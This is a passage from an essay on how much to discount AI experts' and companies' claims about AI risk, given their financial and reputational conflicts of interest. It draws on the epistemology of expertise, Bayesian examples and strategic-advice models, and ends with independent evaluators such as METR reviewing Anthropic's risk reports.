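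Amodei also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs to work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. This is hard to reconcile with the view that companies came up with the idea of a coordinated slowdown only in 2026, to escape a ruinous spending race. Amodei wanted one nine years earlier, when he had no company to protect, and the more commercially minded Brockman apparently saw no profit in it.

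But this history doesn't make the warnings independent evidence of danger, because founders select themselves much as safety researchers do. Someone who believed in 2013 that AI would soon be enormously powerful had reason both to fear it and to start an AI company. Founders would therefore be unusually worried even if the danger were small, and Alexander's reply doesn't address this.

### Companies, their leaders and their staff

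Whether a warning helps a company depends on how people respond. Voluntary testing costs little, and a licensing requirement might keep out competitors, but a prohibition on superintelligence could destroy much of the company's value. A frontier company should therefore want people to worry enough to prefer a careful developer without supporting a ban on superintelligence.

Amodei's public position is close to this. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) disagrees on both points, arguing that very small risks would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. When a company leader says that AI is dangerous but that careful people can build it safely, listeners should be more suspicious of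 the second claim, because it is the one that suits the company.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) shows how a worried leader could justify continuing. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first, and only 60% when anyone else does, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right. But a leader who used it would have to estimate how much safer their company was than its rivals, and a founder with $28 billion in shares would be especially unreliable on that question.

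Leaders can also ask for strict laws that they don't expect to get. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not, so calling for a government slowdown seemed to carry little risk for anyone. It became riskier after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Amodei then made his proposals more detailed, which is some evidence that he had not been bluffing.

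Staff and shareholders have different interests. If the companies agreed to slow down, shareholders would save money on chips and salaries, but researchers would lose the competing job offers that made them rich. A researcher who supports slowing down may therefore be acting against their own interest even when the company would benefit, unless their shares gained more than they lost in pay. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), whose writer missed the chance to sign a staff petition on the subject, blames competition and the companies' need to pay off their debts.

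### Kokotajlo's refusal and Coxon's resignation

Some warnings cost the speaker money, which generally makes them more believable. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company demanded that departing staff sign a promise not to criticise it, and he refused. Alexander says refusing could have cost Kokotajlo $2 million in shares. If Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of losing them, his expected loss was $1 million.

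OpenAI soon abandoned the policy, so he seems to have kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. His refusal is therefore good evidence of what he believed in 2024. Since then, warning about AI has become his job. He runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's effects, and he would now lose more by announcing that the danger had passed than by issuing another warning.

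Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that employees there must stay six months before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, but nobody has published the size of his grant.

If the shares vested evenly over four years, as is common, he would have owned an eighth of them if he had stayed two more months. On a grant of $8 million, that is $1 million. The rest is harder to count as a loss, because he would have had to keep working there for years to earn it. Other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but Mills notes that they had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares.

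Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. The shares probably didn't motivate him, since he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. But he did gain an audience, with more than 115 million views of his post, and he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

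Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what competition would make it do later. His resignation is strong evidence that he believed the danger was real, but not that he saw the company break its promises.

### The petition by 1,171 employees

The staff petition of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for less than its reputation suggests. It warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control the results, and says that society "may need the option to buy time". But it asks only for tools that could slow such research, and does not ask anyone to use them.

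Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most of the signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as the petition's opponents want it to, and only want to avoid an extreme acceleration. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not fixing a rocket engine to the car. Some signatories want to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the petition that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

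Employees risked almost nothing by signing. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, so few junior employees can have feared for their jobs. Suppose the petition made a slowdown one percentage point more likely, and a slowdown would halve the value of the companies' shares. An employee with $6 million in shares would then expect to lose 1% of $3 million, or $30,000. But the petition would have had nearly the same effect without that employee's signature, which accounts for only 1/1,171 of the loss, or about $26.

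The petition shows that worry about automated research is common and respectable inside the companies, which a few resignations could not have established. It can't show how much the signatories would give up for a slowdown. It also suits the companies, because any resulting limits would bind their rivals too.

### What Anthropic's delay cost

In November 2026, Anthropic decided on its own to postpone training its next model from that month to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and this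 pause has already delayed some launches.

We can only guess what the delay cost. Novaknown's ratio of the company's value to its sales implies sales of very roughly $30 billion over the past year. If the new model would have raised sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would have cost about $700 million in revenue. Even if the company's market value fell by that full amount, an employee with $6 million in shares would lose about $2,600, and a founder with $28 billion would lose about $12 million.

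The cost could be much larger if a rival used the six weeks to take Anthropic's customers. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the commenter who gave the 80% and 60% figures noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, so Anthropic may have lost little ground.

Anthropic may even have lost nothing. Another commenter asked whether it had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't check this, although someone replied that employees would probably expose such a public pretence. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

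Moving staff is probably a bigger sacrifice than the delay, and harder to fake. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that make its models more capable. A hundred people are about 2% of the company's employees, but probably a much larger share of those who know how to train a frontier model.

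The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and when Anthropic trains a model in January, it can use whatever its researchers have learned by then.

The forecasters want AI research to pause as soon as possible, so they have a motive to judge six weeks inadequate. They were more impressed by Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. They estimate that if companies kept this up as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

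A delay can be expensive for a company and still do little for everyone else. Amodei said he wanted time to make one model safer and harder to steal, and the two or three days do not measure whether he got it. Outsiders can judge that only if Anthropic publishes what it changed before training began.

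## How much to discount a biased expert

How much to discount an expert's claim depends on what the expert said as well as on how biased they are. If Anthropic announces that its next model is safe to train, most people won't be able to check, but they will know that whoever makes the announcement probably owns shares. Many will conclude that they should believe it less, which is often right, but not for every kind of claim.

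### Judging a claim by its source

Logic textbooks call it a fallacy to reject an argument because of who makes it. Scientists have a similar rule in the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of universalism, which MacCoun (1998) describes as judging work by impersonal criteria and ignoring the investigator's personal attributes. An AI executive could fairly complain that critics who keep mentioning the executive's shares are breaking this rule.

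Listeners don't need to discount an expert for bias when they can check the argument themselves. Suppose an OpenAI researcher argues that a shutdown switch will work because it cuts the power and no other copy of the model exists. A listener who can confirm both facts and see that the conclusion follows doesn't need to know whether the researcher has a financial stake in the company.

But suppose the researcher says only, "I've studied this system for a year and it's safe." The listener has nothing to check, and the only reason to believe the claim is that people like this researcher tend to be right about such things. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You would probably believe the descriptions until you opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold. It would be no fallacy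 to stop believing the speaker then, even though you had learned nothing new about the traffic. A conflict of interest is the same kind of reason for doubt, though a weaker one.

Most expert claims mix argument with testimony. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. An expert's argument usually contains many esoteric premises, so a novice may follow every step and still take the important facts on trust. A biased expert can also choose which facts to present. The researcher could have said only true things about the switch while leaving out a test in which it failed. So bias can be a reason to ask what is missing from an argument even when every stated premise is correct.

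People also disagree about how much checking a novice should attempt. In *Me vs Huemer*, Friedman recommends finding smart people on each side and comparing their arguments. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks this is unworkable and would trust the experts. Friedman's method reduces the need to discount anyone, but it is less helpful for superintelligence, because the arguments on both sides depend on how systems that nobody has built would behave, which few listeners can judge.

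### What Goldman and Anderson would have listeners check

Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other, and lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that the two experts give
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. how third parties rate them, including their qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman claims only that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other reason to prefer either, the novice may trust the other more. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He also notes that an expert's interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out.

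AI experts seldom meet Goldman's conditions, because the rival expert usually has a funder or a reputation to protect too. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a listener should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody knows which of them are, and suggests that we are usually in this situation. Goldman worried more about a bias shared by a whole field than about one expert's fees, because a shared bias would also distort the second and third kinds of evidence. For example, researchers who compete with other fields for money might all form a habit of overstating the strength of their evidence.

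Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody standing there on that day will know. A novice can therefore learn to trust someone who keeps making correct predictions, without understanding how they do it. Novices can check AI experts' short-term forecasts this way, but not their forecasts about controlling a superintelligence.

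Agreement from a second expert supports a claim only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false, which is often not the case when experts share the same errors. A novice watching a debate can also notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. This warning is relevant to AI companies, which can afford good coaching.

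Anderson (2011) is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can judge whether to trust scientists on a question like climate change. The table lists her criteria and a difficulty in applying each one to superintelligence.

| What to judge | Signs to look for | Difficulty with superintelligence |
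|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Training, published research, citations, major prizes | Nobody has studied a real superintelligence |
| Honesty | No conflicts of interest, faked data, cherry-picking or misrepresentation of opponents | Many of the best-informed people have conflicts of interest |
| Responsibility | Submits work to peer review, shares data, responds to refutations | Companies keep much of the evidence secret |
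| Consensus | Literature reviews, representative surveys, reports by scientific academies | Experts disagree, and most don't answer surveys |

On climate change, these criteria all lead to the same conclusion. Anderson cites a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers accepted that humans were changing the climate and none rejected it. She says listeners should accept a consensus of trustworthy experts even if a few turn out to be dishonest, and should suspend judgment until there is a consensus.

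Anderson treats conflicts of interest as a reason to doubt someone's honesty. The experiments with auditors and sellers' agents suggest that this is too narrow, because people can be honest and still biased. An AI researcher might pass all of Anderson's other tests of honesty and still underestimate the danger. Anderson's advice to suspend judgment is also hard to follow when someone has to decide whether to allow a superintelligence, since doing nothing is also a decision. That person needs at least a rough probability, and has to get it from experts who disagree and are probably biased.

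### Seeing bias in people who disagree with us

Listeners may also be poor judges of who is biased. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), Nathan Ballantyne examines "debunking", or rejecting what someone says by attributing a bias to them. The worst way to do this is to assume that you are right and conclude that clever, well-informed people who disagree must be biased, which means you never have to change your mind.

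A better way to argue that someone is biased is to point to something that tends to bias people and show that it applies to them. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a man at a school music contest insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and turns out to be Aksel's father. Ballantyne says we should also look for anything that might counteract the bias. If the father were a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students, his opinion might deserve more respect.

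Ballantyne worries that people rarely make this check and that they apply the whole method unevenly. Psychologists have found that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves. They judge others by their behaviour but themselves by looking inward, which usually doesn't reveal biases. People also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, and so that anyone who disagrees must be uninformed or biased. In one experiment, students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who supported it did.

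People who think fears about AI are exaggerated will readily notice that safety researchers depend on worried donors, while people who fear AI will notice that AI company employees own shares in their employers. Both conflicts of interest are real. But if each group discounts only the experts it disagrees with, both will become more confident in their original views after hearing the same experts.

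Ballantyne compares us to a pilot at high altitude who knows that lack of oxygen impairs judgment without the victim noticing. Feeling clear-headed should not reassure the pilot, who needs an oxygen gauge. We have no such gauge for bias, and Ballantyne is pessimistic about our ability to correct ourselves. He concludes that we should hold many of our controversial opinions less confidently.

A listener can decide how much to discount an expert before learning which side the expert is on, and apply the same discount to experts who share the listener's view. The listener can also look for signs that an expert resists the bias, such as a history of publishing results that embarrassed their employer.

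Ballantyne still accepts discounting in easy cases, including Aksel's father and climate scientists paid by the oil industry. An AI company employee with $6 million in shares seems closer to these cases than a professor whom critics accuse of doubting AI risk because academics enjoy being sceptical. Ballantyne also points out that a juror may discount even an unbiased expert witness, because the lawyer searched for somebody who would support the client. Listeners can discount a company's spokesperson for the same reason.

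### What a conflict of interest does to "safe" and "dangerous"

Suppose that before hearing from any expert, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. A neutral expert calls a system safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it is dangerous. An expert who gains if people think the system is safe calls it safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 70% of the time when it is dangerous.

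If there were 1,000 such systems, 200 of them dangerous, the neutral expert would call 760 safe (720 correctly and 40 wrongly). The chance that a system is dangerous after the neutral expert calls it safe is therefore 40 ÷ 760, or about 5%. The conflicted expert would call 900 safe, including 140 dangerous ones, so the chance of danger would still be about 16%. A verdict of "dangerous" raises the chance to 160 ÷ 240, or about 67%, if it comes from the neutral expert, and to 60 ÷ 100, or 60%, if it comes from the conflicted one.

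Because of the conflict of interest, the expert's reassurance therefore loses most of its value, while a warning keeps most of its value. But the conflicted expert would warn about only 60 of the 200 dangerous systems, whereas the neutral expert would warn about 160.

The table adds two more experts. One benefits from raising alarm, like a safety researcher whose donors expect bad news, and has the same bias in the opposite direction. The other has no conflict of interest but doesn't know much.

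| Expert | Says "safe" when it is safe | Says "safe" when it is dangerous | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after "dangerous" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 90% | 20% | 5% | 67% |
| Gains from reassurance | 95% | 70% | 16% | 60% |
| Gains from alarm | 30% | 5% | 4% | 25% |
| Neutral but poorly informed | 60% | 50% | 17% | 24% |

When an expert who gains from alarm warns that a system is dangerous, a listener who put the probability of danger at 20% should raise it only to 25%. But if the same expert says the system is safe, the listener should be slightly more reassured than if a neutral expert had said so.

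The poorly informed expert is less useful than either of the biased ones. This matters because people often propose replacing company researchers with outsiders who have nothing to gain. If an outsider can't tell safe systems from dangerous ones, their assurance that a system is safe is no more informative than a company researcher's, and their warning is much less informative. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. If that is true of predictions about superintelligence, even the neutral expert in the first row is unrealistically reliable, and listeners should change their beliefs less in response to any expert.

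These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Whatever the real figures are, a listener learns nothing from the word "safe" if the expert is equally likely to say it about safe and dangerous systems. If the conflicted expert said it 95% of the time in both cases, the chance of danger would stay at 20%. People who treat a company's assurance that its product is safe as a sign of danger are right only if the company is more likely to give that assurance when the product is dangerous.

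### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker's own interests if people believe it, like a shareholder's warning that the company's product is dangerous. People usually find such claims especially convincing, but in the example, the conflicted expert's warning was slightly less convincing than the neutral expert's.

The strength of a warning depends on how much more often the expert gives it when there is danger than when there isn't. The neutral expert warns about 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, a ratio of eight to one. The conflicted expert warns about 30% and 5%, a ratio of six to one. If the conflict had instead halved both of the neutral expert's figures, the ratio would still be eight to one, and the conflicted expert's warning would be as convincing as the neutral expert's.

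A statement against interest is more convincing than a neutral expert's warning only if what the expert stands to lose deters mistaken warnings more than correct ones. Suppose the conflicted expert spoke up only when the evidence was overwhelming, and so warned about 30% of dangerous systems but just 2% of safe ones. A warning would then be 15 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one, and the chance of danger after a warning would be about 79%. Such restraint seems plausible for a researcher who would drop a doubtful worry rather than lose money over it. It is less plausible for someone who has quarrelled with their manager, or who is so frightened of AI that no evidence would reassure them.

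The number of people who could have spoken also matters. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on a system, and each has a 0.1% chance of resigning in protest if it is safe and a 0.3% chance if it is dangerous. Suppose also that a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If the listener had chosen one researcher in advance and that person resigned, this estimate should rise to about 43%. If the listener learns only that at least one researcher resigned, it should rise to 27%, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 would resign even if the system were safe. Listeners should therefore ask how many people resigned, and out of how many, before deciding how much weight to give warnings made at personal sacrifice, like those of Kokotajlo and Coxon.

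### When nobody knows which way the bias runs

A listener who knows that an expert always reports half the true risk can double the reported figure. Knowing the direction of a bias helps a lot even when its size is unknown. Suppose the listener thinks the expert is equally likely to be neutral or to gain from reassuring people. If the expert says "safe", the chance of danger is about 11%, and if the expert says "dangerous", it is about 65%. This expert's warning is nearly as strong as one from an expert known to be neutral.

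Not knowing the direction of an expert's bias is much worse than knowing it. Suppose the expert is equally likely to gain from reassurance or from alarm. If the expert says "safe", the chance of danger falls only from 20% to 13%, and if the expert says "dangerous", it rises only to 29%. The warning loses most of its value as evidence because about 88% of warnings would come from experts who gain from alarm, so the listener can't treat a warning as a statement against interest.

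Comparing an expert's past statements with what happened might reveal the direction of their bias, while surveying more experts who share the bias would not. Pavesi (2017) models a listener who can consult an expert twice, without knowing how good the expert's information is or whether the expert favours one option. Repeated consultation gives the expert a reputation to protect. Patients and investors can often learn from repeated advice, but a government that gets bad advice about superintelligence may not have a second chance.

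It is easier to tell which way bias would push AI company staff when they say their employer's safeguards are good enough, which suits the company, than when they say AI could kill everyone. A legislator who wants answers that can be corrected for bias should therefore ask company researchers about their employer's safeguards as well as about AI in general.

### How much a self-interested adviser reveals

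The discussion so far assumes that experts make errors at fixed rates. Economists have also studied experts who choose their words to influence a listener, when the listener knows they are doing so. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed an adviser who knows the truth and a decision-maker who hears the advice and then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that the adviser would reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) found errors in one of the proofs but confirmed the theorem.

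In a simple version of the model, a system's true risk score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants the strictness of the rules to match it. An adviser from the company knows the score but wants the rules to be 10 points less strict. If the regulator believed exact numbers, the adviser would say 60 when the truth was 70. A regulator who realised this would add 10 to whatever the adviser said, the adviser would then start subtracting 20, and so on, so the regulator can't believe any exact number.

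The regulator can believe a vaguer report. Suppose the adviser says "high" for scores above 70 and "low" for scores below 70, and the regulator responds with the middle of the range, 85 or 35. If the true score is 90, the adviser wants 80, and "high" gets much closer. If the true score is 50, the adviser wants 40 and prefers to say "low". If the true score is exactly 70, the adviser wants 60, which is 25 points from either response. So even an adviser who is willing to lie has no reason to.

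"High" narrows the score to a 30-point range, while "low" narrows it only to a 70-point range. As in the earlier example, when an adviser wants to reassure, their warnings are more informative than their reassurances.

The next table shows how much the regulator can still learn from the adviser as their wishes diverge. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between the rules and the true score. With no advice, it would be 28.9 points.

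| How much less strict the adviser wants the rules | Most ranges the adviser can report | Typical error if the adviser advises | Typical error if the adviser decides |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 7 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 5 points | 3 | 12.6 | 5 |
| 10 points | 2 | 17.6 | 10 |
| 25 points | 1 | 28.9 | 25 |

This fits Crawford and Sobel's more general result that advice becomes more informative as the adviser's preferences get closer to the listener's. Once the gap reaches 25 points, the adviser can't credibly report anything.

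The last column is awkward for critics of technocratic deference because, in every row, the regulator does better by letting the biased adviser decide than by asking for advice. An adviser who decides uses everything they know, and their bias shifts the result by only a few points. If they only advise, they have to be vague to be believed. Delegation is worse than having no advice only when the gap exceeds about 29 points.

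But this result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI, such as that the adviser already knows the truth. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to find out. An expert who will make the decision learns what is best for themselves. They show that in some cases an expert who has to persuade someone else gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and that asking for advice then works better than delegating the decision.

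The model also assumes that the adviser shades the advice strategically, whereas most biased experts probably believe what they say. Suppose the adviser sincerely believes and reports that the score is 60 whenever it is 70. A regulator who knows about the 10-point bias can add it back and make no error, while delegating the decision would still produce a 10-point error. The case for keeping experts as advisers rather than delegating to them is therefore stronger when their bias is sincere than when it is strategic, provided someone knows how large the bias is.

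Preferences could also differ greatly over superintelligence. A founder with billions of dollars in shares might accept a much higher risk than someone who owns none, and delegation is better in the model only when the two want roughly the same thing.

### Two advisers with opposite biases

A regulator who can't find a neutral expert could ask two biased ones. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, extends this kind of analysis to two advisers who speak in turn. In their model, consulting the second adviser always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

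The first result comes from a model in which both advisers know the truth exactly, so the second has no new information to offer, only another motive to distort it. In practice, a second opinion usually adds something because researchers know different things. A regulator might learn a good deal about an AI model's weaknesses by asking both OpenAI and Anthropic. The result applies better to whether to prohibit superintelligence, because both companies stand to lose from a prohibition and their researchers have read much the same evidence.

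Suppose the listener in the earlier example asks two experts, one who gains from reassurance and one who gains from alarm, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If both say "safe", the chance of danger falls from 20% to about 3%. If both say "dangerous", it rises to about 67%. If each says what suits them, the two statements cancel out and the chance stays at 20%.

With these figures, each expert would say what suits them about two-thirds of the time. Viewers may therefore learn very little from a televised debate between an AI executive and a safety campaigner, even if both are well informed. Viewers would learn more from anything the two agreed on, for example that a particular safety test had failed.

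Krishna and Morgan found that advisers with opposing biases could even reveal the whole truth if each had a chance to rebut the other. Roughly speaking, an adviser who exaggerates can be exposed by the opponent, and so has less reason to exaggerate. Rebuttal has done less for forecasts of AI risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute had worried and sceptical participants spend weeks examining their disagreement, the two groups barely moved closer. This doesn't refute the model, because those participants were probably sincere and didn't know the truth, so rebuttal couldn't draw it out of them.

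Asking more people can also make a biased adviser less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader with two possible advisers, one who shares the leader's aims but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. The leader can consult either or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to consult only that adviser, because dropping the like-minded one keeps the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should replace the better-informed adviser.

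A likely reason is that a leader with two sources reacts less to each, so either source can exaggerate with less risk of pushing the decision too far. A government that hears from both frontier company staff and independent academics could therefore get less honest answers from the company staff than if it had asked only them. But it could hardly ignore the academics in a public debate about superintelligence, and their knowledge might be worth more than the honesty it lost.

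## Whether disclosure, recusal and independent panels can restore trust

Someone who wants experts to decide about superintelligence can accept that many of today's experts are biased and still not want the public to decide. They can argue that society should choose its experts more carefully and supervise them better, as medicine and accounting have tried to do for decades. The strength of that argument depends on whether disclosure, recusal and independent panels work, and whether they would work for AI.

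### Declaring an interest

The most common remedy is disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy includes it. It costs little and doesn't require anyone to give up money. In theory, listeners who know about an expert's interest will discount the advice by the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. An adviser who had examined a jar closely suggested its value to a participant who had seen it only briefly from a distance. The participant then guessed the value and earned more for a closer guess. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if the participant knew about this incentive. The average guesses in the three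 cases were about $14, $17 and $18. Disclosure raised the suggestions by about $4, but participants discounted them by only about $3 more, so their guesses ended up higher than without disclosure.

Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect the listener to discount their advice, or because they feel that having given fair warning, they no longer have to be impartial. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. That would help people judge advice about superintelligence only if someone could find an unbiased adviser.

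Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest, but could feel more pressure to comply because they now knew the adviser would lose out if they refused. A minister who meets a company's founder in person might feel this pressure, though a newspaper reader is unlikely to.

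Later work is more mixed. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make things worse and might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But competition can discipline advisers only if clients eventually find out whose advice was good, and nobody can check advice about superintelligence that way before acting on it.

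Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experimental results conflict and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can limit the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped run the original experiment, so he has a reputational stake in this answer. Still, the argument fits AI well, because a researcher who sincerely believes a system is safe gives listeners no sign of lying.

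Disclosure is still useful. Much of the evidence about sponsored drug trials exists only because researchers could find out who paid for the trials. But disclosure probably helps people who choose experts, such as the organisers of a panel, more than people who must decide how far to believe them.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Disclosure leaves the conflict of interest in place, but a company could remove part of it by changing how it pays people. Some people in AI safety have proposed that companies pay risk evaluators, the staff who judge whether a new model is safe to release, entirely in cash, so that stopping a release would not cost the evaluators a lot of money.

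Replacing evaluators' shares would cost little. A rough estimate from an online discussion in 2024 put a mid-level researcher's pay at a large AI company at up to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. At that rate, replacing the shares of 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year. Each of Anthropic's founders received more than nine times that amount for the shares they sold in November.

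The main objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is that shareholders are better at persuading their colleagues. When an evaluator with $6 million in shares says that a release must stop, everyone can see that the evaluator stands to lose money. Colleagues may also treat an evaluator on the same pay as one of themselves, and an evaluator on special terms as an agent of the AI safety movement. Supporters of cash pay reply that a company should act on an estimate of risk regardless of how loyal the evaluator is or how much the evaluator stands to lose. Companies should do this, but the objection is about companies that don't.

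The disagreement depends on how often evaluators warn of danger and how often the company obeys them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company assesses 200 dangerous models. Evaluators who own shares speak up only when the evidence is overwhelming, so they flag 30% of these models, or 60. Evaluators paid in cash flag 80%, or 160. Even if the company would obey every warning from the shareholders, it would stop more dangerous models by using the cash-paid evaluators, provided it obeyed more than 37.5% (60 ÷ 160) of their warnings.

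They would probably also raise more false alarms. If they wrongly flagged 10% of the 800 safe models and shareholders flagged 2%, the company would get 80 false alarms instead of 16, and might start ignoring their warnings. Even so, 38% is a low threshold. If a company ignored most warnings from its own evaluators, changing how it paid them wouldn't solve the problem.

Other schemes would have unintended effects. Shares that paid out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial would penalise a reckless release, but they would also be worthless if nobody built the technology, so their owners would still have a reason to favour building it. A large prize for evaluators whose warnings proved correct would exclude anyone who couldn't afford to work unpaid until then, and some warnings could be confirmed only after the disaster they predicted.

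Paying evaluators in cash also wouldn't remove their existing shares or loyalties. An evaluator who joined Anthropic in 2022 would keep the shares already earned. In the valuation experiments, agents were biased towards their clients however the experimenters paid them. The chief executive, who usually makes the final decision, would also still own shares.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside evaluator can avoid both owning shares in an AI company and being loyal to it as an employer. The most developed example is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own systems. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that METR says it takes no money from frontier companies.

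METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

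In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. These verdicts suggest that METR isn't just telling Anthropic what it wants to hear. Judging a model too dangerous to use would be a harder test of METR's independence.

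Anthropic controls what METR can see and much of what it can publish. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

In mid-October, Anthropic announced better terms. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

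METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had much more access than for the October review, but Anthropic could still redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

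Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR accepts free use of companies' models, which is worth a lot of money even if its staff could not ethically sell it. It has also received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in Anthropic. METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss the government's examiners.

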